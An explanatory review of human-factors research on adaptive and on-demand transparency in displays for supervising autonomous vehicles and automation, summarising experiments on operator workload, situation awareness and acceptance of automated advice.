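# Adaptive and On-Demand Transparency in the Supervision of Autonomous Systems

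## What does it mean to vary how much an autonomous system shows?

Adaptive and on-demand transparency are two ways of designing the screens people use to supervise drones, aircraft automation, ships and robots. Transparency here means how much an interface shows of a system's goals, reasoning, uncertainty and predicted outcomes. A conventional interface shows the same kinds of information throughout a task. With on-demand transparency, the operator chooses when to see more. With adaptive transparency, the system adjusts how much it shows based on an estimate of the operator's state or the situation. Both designs address the problem that operators must read an explanation to benefit from it, which takes time and attention they also need for the rest of the job.

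Research on this subject belongs mostly to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it is military. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, just over half of which had military settings. It also distinguishes two meanings of "transparency". An engineer of remote-controlled robots may call a system transparent when the operator can forget that it is there ("seeing through"). Supervisors instead need to be able to inspect a system's inner workings ("seeing into"), and this report uses the word in that sense.

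### One operator, two vehicles

An operator looks at a map showing a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, say one that flies and one that drives, and has 25 seconds to choose which one to send. Software called the Recommender has labelled the flying vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The operator can accept its advice by clicking Plan A or reject it by clicking Plan B. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to university students, 200 missions each.

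Which vehicle is better depends on its travel time, how easily third parties could discover it, and how much fuel it burns. Lower is better on all three, but each mission weights them differently. The operator can more or less decide on one quantity alone when the weights are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, but not when they are 45, 45 and 10. Yellow symbols on the map mark rain and other conditions, which change a vehicle's figures only if they are on its route. The operator could therefore in principle work out the answer unaided. Transparency adds a view of how the Recommender reached its own answer.

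The usual way to sort that information is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). On this operator's screen, its three levels are roughly as follows.

- **Level 1, goals and actions.** The screen names Plan A and Plan B. A table shows how much importance the Recommender attaches to time, discoverability and fuel, with taller rows for heavier weights.
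- **Level 2, reasoning.** The table also marks which vehicle the Recommender rates "better" and which "poorer" on each quantity. Small symbols show which conditions, such as rain, went into the calculation.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes.** Bar graphs give the time, discoverability and fuel that the Recommender expects for each vehicle once those conditions have had their effect.

Suppose rain on the flying vehicle's route will add six minutes to its journey, and the Recommender has missed it. An operator with only Level 1 sees the words "Plan A" and has to redo the arithmetic to find the error. An operator with all three levels on screen can find it faster, but only by comparing the map, which shows a rain symbol, with the time bar, which has no rain symbol above it. A visible error is not always a reason to reject the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues deliberately put errors into a tenth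 of the missions on which the advice was right, and these errors were too small to change the answer.

Their students saw either Level 1 alone or all three levels together, with no separate screen for Level 2. Other researchers have divided the information into more layers. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes an interface that Stowers and colleagues tested in 2016, also with two plans to choose between. Its reasoning layer included the sentence "Hawk is the fastest UAV". The next layer added that Hawk would probably arrive first. A further layer showed that the length of the search was unknown and that the software assumed it would be short. Chen and colleagues had included this kind of uncertainty in Level 3, whereas Stowers and colleagues gave it a separate layer. "High transparency" therefore refers to different screens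 in different experiments, so a comparison of "low" with "high" is primarily evidence about the two screens tested, rather than about transparency in general.

### Supervision, awareness and workload

The operator in the example never steers either vehicle. In this kind of work, called supervisory control, a person monitors, approves or corrects what an automated system does instead of doing it by hand. It ranges from answering a proposal, as in the example, to directing several vehicles at once, to watching a system that seldom needs intervention.

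To supervise an autonomous system well, a person needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided in 1995 into perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Bhaskara gives the example of a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, understands what their spacing and position imply about their objective, and then judges how likely they are to attack. The SAT model uses the same three levels to describe what a screen shows rather than what a person knows. A projection can therefore be made by the operator or displayed by the system, and a displayed one can spare the operator some calculation.

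Endsley's account and that of Chen and colleagues also differ in a way that matters for any design that withholds information. In Endsley's account, foresight depends on perception and understanding. Chen and colleagues do not require a display to build up in the same way. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome (Levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning in between. This is an argument for showing different information at different times, but it leaves open how to determine what to show when.

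Researchers measure situation awareness either by asking people to rate their own, as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does, or by asking them questions about the situation and scoring the answers. The results can differ because a person may feel well informed and be wrong.

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks use. Experimenters can't observe it directly, so they rely on several indirect measures.

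The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). The operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. The operator then goes through the fifteen possible pairs of these and chooses which of each pair contributed more to the workload. Each item's weight is the number of times it was chosen, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. The index remains standard; for example, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) pairs it with SART. Its drawback here is that people usually fill it in after a whole block of work, so the score can hide one hard minute. Tatasciore and colleagues instead asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 after every mission, which is cruder but tracks changes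 in workload more closely.

Other measures do not depend on the operator's opinion. An experimenter can add a secondary task, such as answering radio messages, and measure how much performance on it drops as the main task gets harder. Response times are easy to record but ambiguous, because a slow answer may come from an overloaded operator or from a careful one who read the explanation. Eye-trackers record where the operator looks and pupil size. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light. Gaze data can also show whether the operator looked at the explanation.

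### Scoring how people use advice

In each mission in the example, the operator accepts correct advice, rejects correct advice (disuse), accepts wrong advice (misuse) or rejects wrong advice. The hit rate is the share of correct advice the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice the operator rejects. With only two plans, rejecting a wrong recommendation automatically selects the right one. In other tasks, the operator can rightly override the system and then make a wrong correction, which Chen and colleagues list as a further outcome.

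Neither rate means much without the other. An operator who clicks Plan A every time has a perfect hit rate and catches nothing. Experimenters therefore combine the two into a measure of sensitivity, how well a person tells correct advice from wrong, and a measure of bias, how far the person leans towards agreeing regardless. Let *H* be the hit rate and *F* the share of wrong advice accepted, which is one minus the correct rejection rate. Then

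sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means that the person accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A negative *c* means a lean towards agreement.

The made-up scores below are for 100 missions, with a recommender that is right on 75 of them, the reliability that Tatasciore and colleagues chose. One operator has a sparse display, and two others have a fuller one.

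| | Correct advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | *d′* | *c* | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse display | 60 | 17 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.31 | −0.19 | 77 |
| Fuller display, operator X | 69 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.87 | −0.47 | 86 |
| Fuller display, operator Y | 69 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1.35 | −0.73 | 81 |

Operator X makes nine more right choices than the operator with the sparse display and has clearly higher sensitivity. All nine come from accepting good advice, and X accepts eight wrong recommendations, the same number as the operator with the sparse display. Operator Y is hardly better than the operator with the sparse display at telling good advice from bad, and mostly agrees more often. Because the advice is usually right, this raises the number of right choices from 77 to 81, but it also raises the number of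 wrong recommendations accepted from eight to thirteen.

So a display can produce "more accurate use of automation" without helping supervisors catch the errors they are there to catch. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a needless override wastes some fuel and a wrong acceptance loses a vehicle, the correct rejection rate is the figure to look at first. A rise in trust isn't conclusive evidence that a display helps, either, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a transparent display of an unreliable system should make people trust it less.

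### Who decides, what prompts a change, and what changes

A designer who wants to vary transparency has several choices to make. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) provides most of the terms for describing them, although its framework covers every kind of system that adapts to its user.

The designer can decide in advance what an autonomous system shows, or the operator or the system can decide during the task. Feigh and colleagues follow an older convention in calling a system adaptable when the human controls the change and adaptive when the human does not. The literature has several names for transparency that the human controls. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) called it demand-driven in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, and Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) called it adaptable in *Adaptable Automation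 Transparency*. The term "on-demand transparency" covers both.

The change also needs a trigger, which may be a request, an estimate of the operator's workload or trust, time pressure, an anomaly in the system or its surroundings, or a new phase of the task. Airliner alerting systems, for example, routinely hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing. An engineer wrote that rule years earlier and the aircraft only detects that the phase has begun, but the display still counts as adaptive because it changes with the situation and without a request. Feigh and colleagues add that the designer must specify how long the change lasts and what ends it, as well as what triggers it.

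The change can take several forms. An interface may show more or fewer items at the same SAT level, for instance by dropping the fuel row when fuel hardly matters. It may add or remove a whole level. It may keep the content but change the format, from text to graph or from picture to sound; *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) treats the modality and richness of feedback as separate variables for this reason. Or it may change only the timing, so that the same explanation arrives earlier, later or in pieces.

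The designs that experimenters have compared differ mainly in who decides and what prompts the change.

| Design | Who decides | What prompts a change | What the operator with two vehicles would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Designer | Nothing | The bar graphs on every mission, or on none |
| Sequential | Designer | Completing the previous step | All the explanation, one piece after another in a set order |
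| On-demand | Operator | A request | The plans and weights, with a button that brings up the graphs |
| Adaptive | System | Estimated workload or trust, time pressure, phase, anomaly | Graphs that appear or disappear without a request |

Sequential transparency is the odd one out, because it varies the timing and never the total. It also comes closest to making people read.

On-demand designs differ in when the operator can ask for more information. In one of their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues showed participants the mission for six seconds without advice, then had them choose low or high transparency before the recommendation appeared. In another, participants saw the advice and the low-transparency display from the start and could click to see the rest at any time during the 30-second mission. Operators who choose before seeing the advice have to guess how hard the mission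 will be, while those who choose afterwards can respond to something odd in the advice, if they notice it. Asking is also a small task, and Feigh and colleagues observe that operators may lack the time and attention for it.

An adaptive design removes that burden, but the system must then judge what the operator needs. The controller in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) estimates trust and workload during the task and sets the level of transparency that should give the best performance. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose something similar for people who oversee autonomous ships from shore. A poor estimate can do harm. Feigh and colleagues give the example of a pilot with a failed engine whose display offers routine weather updates instead of places to land.

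### Adaptive transparency is not adaptive automation

Adaptive automation, in the usual narrow sense, changes who does the task. If the operator with two vehicles became overloaded, adaptive automation might let the Recommender dispatch Plan A by itself. Adaptive transparency would change only what the screen shows about the decision. The operator would still have to judge the advice and decide, perhaps with less to read.

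Researchers do not keep the terms separate. Feigh and colleagues use "adaptive automation" for every kind of change, including changes to what a display contains, and *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* applies the phrase to a controller that varies only transparency. Readers can therefore easily mistake experiments on handing tasks back and forth between human and machine, many of them in simulated cockpits, for evidence about displays.

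Real systems can also do both at once. Feigh and colleagues describe a Communications Scheduler for soldiers that responds to high workload by sorting incoming messages, which the soldier would otherwise do. It also reorders the messages and stops pushing them, so the soldier must fetch them when there is time. If soldiers perform better with such a system, it might be because they have less to read at the wrong moment or because they have less to do. Comparing the whole system with an ordinary radio could not distinguish these explanations.

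## Why not show everything all the time?

Persistent full transparency, in which the display always shows everything, is the simplest alternative to a display that changes. It doesn't require an estimate of the operator's workload or a request from the operator, and it can't leave out the one item that matters. But operators have to read it. If reading it took little time or effort, designers would have little reason to build anything more elaborate. The case for adaptive and on-demand designs therefore rests partly on experiments that include neither and instead compare a sparse fixed display with a full one.

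### What fuller displays improve

The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers experiments published up to January 2021. The reviewers screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, the oldest from 2014, all of which compared showing people less information with showing them more. They thought that better situation awareness might require extra mental effort, but only two studies found higher workload with the fuller display, and the others that reported workload found no change or a reduction. Nine studies measured situation awareness, which either improved or stayed the same. None found that people made less accurate decisions about the automation's proposals.

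The benefit of transparency depended on what participants had to do. In six studies, they responded to a system's proposals. For instance, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked the landing sites that a flight planner recommended for diverted aircraft. In these studies, transparency generally helped people accept good proposals and reject bad ones without changing their workload, although its effect on response times was mixed. In five studies, participants supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, and most of these results also favoured the fuller display. In the other six, participants only watched, and the results are unclear, partly because there was almost no performance to measure.

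The 17 studies reported their statistics too unevenly for the reviewers to combine the results, so the review shows the direction of the effects but not their size. Twelve studies tested students or other laypeople, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice caught

Later work on the two-vehicle task better indicates where the benefit comes from, because one laboratory has repeated nearly the same comparison several times. In 2025 Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, giving more weight to those with more precise results. With the fuller fixed display, participants on average accepted more of the correct advice, were better at telling correct advice from wrong and reached correct decisions faster. They also rated their workload lower and their trust in the Recommender higher. But they did not reject more of the wrong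 advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the advice. The average for speed excludes one experiment that controlled the time available, and the average for workload excludes another that mixed the two displays within a block.

Two of the six experiments were new in 2025. In the first, 73 students accepted 88 per cent of correct advice with the sparse display and 92 per cent with the full one. Their bias *c* moved from −0.30 to −0.48, a clear shift towards agreement, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. They resemble operator Y in the previous section's made-up scores, who mostly agreed more often. In the second, 88 students also accepted more correct advice with the full display and reached correct decisions faster, but they rejected about as much wrong advice as with the sparse display.

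The second experiment also suggests that people have to learn to use a full display. Each student completed three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, students using the full display did no better than those using the sparse one. In the last block, those using the full display accepted more correct advice, had higher sensitivity and were faster. A short trial with newcomers could therefore miss a benefit that appears after an hour or two of practice.

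The design of the task may explain why a display that exposes errors would not help people catch them. A green outline on the graph marks the better vehicle, but when the Recommender misses a condition such as rain, it may put that outline around the wrong bar. The explanation then matches the wrong advice, and an operator who glances at the graph without comparing it with the map sees apparent support for Plan A. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people often just glance because they prefer to spend as little effort on a decision as they can.

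People seem to check more when they expect errors. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told participants before each block how reliable the Recommender would be. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. This is awkward for real supervision because engineers try to build systems that are seldom wrong, and participants were least inclined to look for errors in such systems.

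In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found that students who were told how confident the Recommender was in its advice did no better overall than students who weren't. On each mission, 67 of the 131 students saw a label saying the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and the other 64 never saw it. When confidence was lower, the students who saw the label rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice, took longer and reported higher workload. The full display didn't help them use the label, since they shifted between trusting and doubting the Recommender by about the same amount with either display.

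In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested explanations with and without a recommendation. They expected explanations to help most when participants had no recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. Instead, explanations improved decisions only when they accompanied a recommendation, even though participants seemed to scrutinise them more closely without one. This fits the pattern in the pooled analysis, where much of the effect of an explanation is to make people more willing to take advice that is usually good.

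Studies in this area often find that people lean towards agreeing with the agent, but not always. Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) found that in highly critical situations, people complied less with an agent that showed them its projections of the environment. By contrast, an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that fuller transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity. Designers therefore can't assume that adding information will make people more likely to agree, or less.

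### The time it takes to read

Showing operators a system's reasoning can slow them down even when their workload ratings don't rise. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers ships clear of collisions and groundings, at four levels of transparency. The navigators' situation awareness improved with more transparency and their workload did not rise, but they took longer to understand the situation when the display included the system's reasoning.

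Navigators helped design these displays, which may help explain the good result. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision, then developed the displays in workshops with five.

A navigator who sees a crossing vessel half an hour away has plenty of time for the extra reading, but one who supervises several ships from shore and has just received an alarm from one of them may not. Navigators in the experiment had to interpret a situation, but they did not have to supervise a second ship at the same time.

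Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested time pressure directly by giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. People with 12 seconds used the automation less accurately and caught fewer of its errors, according to the summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Fuller transparency improved accuracy overall, again mainly because people accepted more correct advice, but it did not cancel the harm from time pressure.

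Participants in the experiment lost accuracy because they had less time, and the fuller display was still an advantage on average. The experiment therefore does not support stripping the display when time is short. It does rule out relying on a full display to make up for the accuracy operators lose when they are hurried.

Time pressure causes trouble in other tasks as well. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieger and Manzey (2022), who gave people 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit hurt performance with or without a decision aid, and people with the aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. In their own experiment, Salatino and colleagues gave 36 Belgian military cadets and officers 15 or 4 seconds to decide on simulated drone attacks. The participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions under the shorter limit, but only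 the type of scenario had a reported effect on what they decided. Neither experiment varied transparency, so the results don't show what information a designer should leave out.

### Four tasks at once

The operator with two vehicles makes one decision at a time, which pilots can rarely do. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army report dated November 2025, describes a test of 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flying hours each. In a desktop simulation, they did four tasks at once: pressing joystick buttons to turn off warning lights, retuning radios when they heard their callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target and pumping fuel between tanks.

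Software could take over any of these tasks, and performed them about as well as a novice or slightly better. It decided when to do so using a model that gives a workload score to each of 192 combinations of task demands, without any sensors on the aviator. When the score rose above a red line, the software picked the task whose removal was predicted to reduce workload the most. When the score fell below a green line, it picked a task to hand back. In the voluntary conditions, it only suggested the change, by turning a switch red or green. In the forced conditions, it made the change itself, and the aviator could not reverse it. This is adaptive automation rather than adaptive transparency, because the display stayed the same throughout each condition.

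The transparent display added one panel, which plotted the model's estimate of the aviator's current workload and the thresholds at which the software would turn automation on or off. The panel also let the aviator alter, to some extent, how the software made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches. The panel explained why the software would take or return a task but, as Vogl and colleagues describe it, didn't help with the lights, radios, circle or fuel. Because the panel added both information and control, the experiment can't separate their effects.

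Each aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations of display and handoff. From time to time the simulation froze, and the aviators answered questions that tested their perception, comprehension and projection.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel raised workload (η² = 0.35) and reduced situation awareness (η² = 0.29), but had no reliable effect on trust. η² is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with the difference between conditions, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.14 large. Voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness (0.58) and trust (0.34) but had no reliable effect on workload. The panel's effects on workload (0.29) and situation awareness (0.24) also depended on the type of handoff. Vogl and colleagues rank the opaque display with voluntary handoffs as the best combination, and attribute lower workload, better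 comprehension and better projection to opaque displays.

The averages in the same report fit only part of this. The table below gives the main ones. Vogl and colleagues negated the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean higher workload. The table omits those minus signs, so higher is better in every row except the two workload ratings at the top and, arguably, the last row.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary | Effect of the panel (partial η²) |
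|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload after each block (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | not reliable |
| Workload rated during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | not reliable |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 0.46 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 | not reliable |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
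| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Returns of gaze to the tracking task | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.32 |

The aviators did not report higher workload with the panel on either scale. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between displays, and both were better with the panel. There is little doubt about the direction, since Vogl and colleagues say they reversed these scores because higher original values meant better performance. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) also defines the warning-light score so that faster responses earn more points. Yet the 2026 report cites the same two measures as evidence that the panel made performance worse.

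The contradiction seems to come from the report's discriminant functions. A discriminant function is a weighted sum of measurements, with weights chosen to separate the conditions as sharply as possible. The one for workload correctly separated transparent from opaque conditions in 97 per cent of cases, which shows that the conditions differed but not which was better. Multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score had large positive weights, and the opaque conditions scored higher on the function. Vogl and colleagues had reversed both measures so that higher numbers meant worse performance, so the function agrees with the table that multitasking and monitoring were worse with the opaque display. However, they interpreted the higher scores as better performance. Pupil size also had a positive weight, and the aviators' pupils widened more with the opaque display, a sign of effort, although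 this difference was not reliable on its own.

The overall test of workload does not show whether workload rose or fell either. Before running it, Vogl and colleagues reduced the ten measures to seven principal components, which are combinations of measures that tend to vary together. Unless the analyst fixes the direction of a component, it is arbitrary whether a high score means more workload or less. The degrees of freedom they report, 1 and 23, are also those of a test on one combined score per aviator, rather than on seven scores considered together. A large effect on such a score could mean that workload rose, that it fell, or that some measures rose while others fell.

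The claim about projection has a similar problem. The table shows far better projection with the transparent panel. The opaque conditions again scored higher on the discriminant function for situation awareness, which gives comprehension a positive weight and projection a negative one. This result is consistent with better comprehension and worse projection with the opaque display, but the paper describes it as an improvement in both.

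According to the note to Vogl and colleagues' table, higher numbers mean better awareness, and elsewhere in the report they credit transparency with supporting projection. Both points count against a reading that could support their claim, in which a larger number means a larger error and 0.21 is therefore a better score than 0.72. That reading is possible because some of the questions had numerical answers, such as how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, and these were scored by how far the answer was from the truth.

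The finding on comprehension is better supported. Comprehension was higher with the opaque display, but the difference was much larger when the software forced the handoff (0.70 against 0.57) than when the pilot decided (0.85 against 0.82). Whether the handoff was voluntary had a larger effect than the display did. One of the comprehension questions was which tasks the software had recently taken over, and people who had flipped the switches themselves would find that easier to answer.

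Eye-tracking also showed that the aviators looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often when the panel was on screen, as one would expect if it competed for their gaze, although their scores on those tasks did not reliably change. With voluntary handoffs, they spent less time watching the fuel task while the software was running it. The authors interpret this as higher trust, but they had set the software to score only about 80 per cent on that task, so it is not clear that watching it less was wise.

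Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default in demanding flight, with transparency available on demand or in selected phases such as training and quieter periods. They didn't test on-demand or phase-based transparency, since every aviator had the panel either for the whole ten minutes or not at all. The recommendation may be right, but the experiment provides little evidence for it.

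### Why the results differ

Reading a sentence usually takes longer than recognising a symbol, so some of the disagreement about workload could come from display format. The two studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues that found higher workload give this idea mixed support. In one, people supervised a robot in a maze, and the fuller display raised their NASA-TLX scores, mainly on the item for physical demand. The experimenters attributed this to the additional text, and participants may have counted reading it as physical effort. In the other, people watched an autonomous squad member, a robot that accompanies soldiers. Their gaze rested longer on the display when it showed the robot's motives, predictions and uncertainty, even though this extra information appeared as icons.

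Information given in words has also helped operators. Nuclear control room operators found their task less complex when the plant's automation reported its actions in speech and on screen. Drone operators had better situation awareness when a vehicle could send them plain requests to take over its altitude and speed. All 17 studies compared less information with more, so they can't show whether presenting the same information in a different form would have changed the results. Heavy text is reasonable to avoid, but the evidence that it explains the conflicting workload results is little more than one experiment and the interpretation published with it.

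The number of tasks probably matters more. In the vehicle task, the bar graphs save the operator some arithmetic, which would explain why people with more on screen could be faster and report lower workload. The Army panel didn't save the aviators any calculation, and checking it meant looking away from one of four tasks that continued in the meantime. But even useful information has limits. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which greater transparency did not remove the disadvantage of having a second task to do by hand.

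Where to put the information is harder to judge. The review includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays announced what the automation was doing or showed it beside the pumps, valves and other components it controlled. The operators responded faster, detected more problems and found the task less complex. In the third, the information appeared on separate, dedicated displays. The benefits disappeared, and the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less. The reviewers suggest that these displays may have drawn attention away from the plant.

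This is weaker evidence for putting explanations where operators already look than it seems, because the third experiment also changed the automation, from systems that ran single components to an agent that ran the whole plant. Watching an agent and a plant at the same time may be harder wherever the designer puts the information. The Army study has the same weakness, because its separate panel also had different content from anything in the vehicle experiments.

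Expertise does not fully explain who benefits from fuller displays. Students, navigators and nuclear operators have all benefited from them, and nuclear operators produced both the best and some of the worst results in the review. Professionals can also be new to the system being tested. The Army aviators were expert pilots, but they were new to this simulation and had some training and four short practice runs beforehand. If the students needed most of an experiment to learn to use their graphs, the aviators may have needed more time with an unfamiliar panel than their ten-minute sessions gave them.

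The distinction that best fits all these results is whether the information saves the operator work. A projected arrival time does, so a designer has little reason to hide it from an operator choosing between two vehicles. A graph of the operator's own estimated workload does not, at least while the operator is trying to keep a circle on target. Most of the system's reasoning falls in between. It is useful when the system's advice is wrong, but only if the operator takes the time to compare it with the world outside the display, and showing it constantly has not reliably made operators do that.

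## What happens when operators must ask for the reasoning?

Much of the hope for on-demand transparency rests on the assumption that operators who click a button to see an explanation want to read it. Tatasciore and colleagues draw this assumption from theories of attention, which hold that people seek out information, and think harder about it, when they expect it to be valuable. If so, a student in the two-vehicle task who chooses to open the bar graphs should be more likely to compare them with the map, and to notice that a rain symbol is missing, than a student who always has the graphs on screen. On-demand transparency might also save time, since operators need not read explanations of advice they can already judge.

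An on-demand display saves operators time on missions where they don't ask for the reasoning, but on those missions they have only the sparse display to go by. It will produce better decisions than an always-full display only if operators read the explanations they request more carefully than they otherwise would, and by enough to make up for the ones they never open.

When Tatasciore and colleagues published two experiments in 2025 on whether operators ask for the reasoning, they knew of only one similar earlier study.

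### Tabs against a forced walk-through

Vered and colleagues published that earlier study in full in 2020. The sample size and averages below come from a short account they published under the same title in Madumal, Singh and colleagues' 2018 workshop proceedings, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*.

Thirty-six students used various uncrewed vehicles to monitor assets on land and at sea, following set protocols and responding to alerts. In each scenario, a planning agent recommended two plans, and the student had to pick the better one or declare both unsuitable. The researchers made the scenarios complex enough that students would need the agent's help. The agent's explanation had three layers: the facts it had received, what it inferred from them (for instance, how the weather affected an aircraft's availability), and what it predicted would happen, including how uncertain the predictions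 were. With on-demand transparency, students opened whichever layers they wanted through tabs in a corner of the screen. With sequential transparency, they had to go through the layers in a fixed order.

According to Tatasciore and colleagues, students with on-demand transparency asked for the fuller information on 68 per cent of trials. They took about 15 per cent less time to respond than with the fixed order, averaging 55.5 against 65.0 (the 2018 account gives the unit as per cent, presumably a mistake for seconds). They also rated their trust in the agent higher, at 4.04 against 3.66. They were right 55 per cent of the time against 51 per cent, and rated usability at 2.23 against 2.13, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

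The 2018 account describes these results inconsistently. In one place it reports the same performance and usability, and in another it reports better performance and a system that was "much easier to use", which the averages don't support. It also claims a reduction in workload but reports no measure of it. Even the finding of "similar accuracy" is imprecise. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 and 27 points, so an experiment with 36 students could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

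The choice of comparison limits the study more than its size does. No participant had an explanation that stayed on screen and that they were free to ignore. Sequential transparency makes people spend time on every layer, so a design that lets them skip some will almost inevitably be faster, and students may have trusted the agent more partly because they found it less tedious. The experiment gives some reason to think that people don't need to be taken through every layer of the explanation. But a persistent display would also have let them skip what they didn't need, and they wouldn't have had to click to see the rest.

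### Choosing before the advice appears

Tatasciore and colleagues made the missing comparison, using their two-vehicle task. In the first experiment, 73 students watched a 25-minute presentation, practised 20 missions without advice, and then completed 150 missions with the Recommender, which was right on 80 per cent of them. The students knew that the Recommender was highly reliable but imperfect. After each mission they learned whether they and the Recommender had been right, and they could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars.

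In the fixed block, 50 missions had the sparse display and 50 had the full one, in random order. In the on-demand block of 50 missions, the students chose between the two displays on each mission. Some students did the fixed block first, and others did the on-demand block first.

Students previewed each mission for six seconds, without the advice or the vehicles' scores, and rated how hard it looked before making this choice. In the fixed block, they confirmed the display the researchers had assigned, so both kinds of mission involved a similar step. They then had up to 24 seconds to decide.

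On average, students chose the full display on 39 per cent of missions, and they chose it more often when the mission looked hard. Few students were close to that average. Twelve never chose the full display, four chose it every time, and the standard deviation was 36 percentage points.

In the on-demand block, the students accepted 91 per cent of correct advice, and their bias *c* was −0.42. Both figures were closer to those for the permanent full display (92 per cent and −0.48) than to those for the sparse one (88 per cent and −0.30). But the students were no better at telling correct advice from wrong, and they did not reject more wrong advice or decide faster. In the raw averages, they rejected the most wrong advice with the sparse display and the least with the full one, although this pattern could easily be chance (*p* = 0.09).

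Students rated their workload higher after the on-demand block than after the fixed block, even though the on-demand block was half as long. Tatasciore and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that deciding whether to look takes mental effort. Trust and usability ratings did not differ. The fixed block mixed missions with sparse and full displays, so these ratings can't show how choosing compares with either display alone.

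### One click for more

The second experiment, with 88 new students, corrected this and made asking more natural. Each student did 50 missions with the sparse display, 50 with the full one and 50 on demand, in separate blocks whose order varied. There was no preview or difficulty rating. In the on-demand block, students saw the advice from the start and could click for the full display at any time. They rated their workload after every mission.

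The students asked for the reasoning on 43 per cent of missions, hardly more than in the first experiment, although they could now look at the advice before deciding. They also varied even more in how often they asked, with 21 never asking and 12 always asking. For those 33, more than a third of the sample, the on-demand block was in effect another fixed-display block.

The results for on-demand transparency in the two experiments were as follows.

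| | Experiment 1 (73 students) | Experiment 2 (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | More than with the sparse display, about the same as with the full one | More than with the sparse display, no reliable difference from the full one (*p* = 0.053) |
| Wrong advice rejected | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Sensitivity | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
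| Lean towards agreement | Stronger than with the sparse display | No reliable difference |
| Decision time | No reliable difference | No reliable difference from either fixed display |
| Workload | Higher than in the block that mixed the two displays | No reliable difference |
| Trust | Same as in the block that mixed the two displays | Higher than with the sparse display, same as with the full one |

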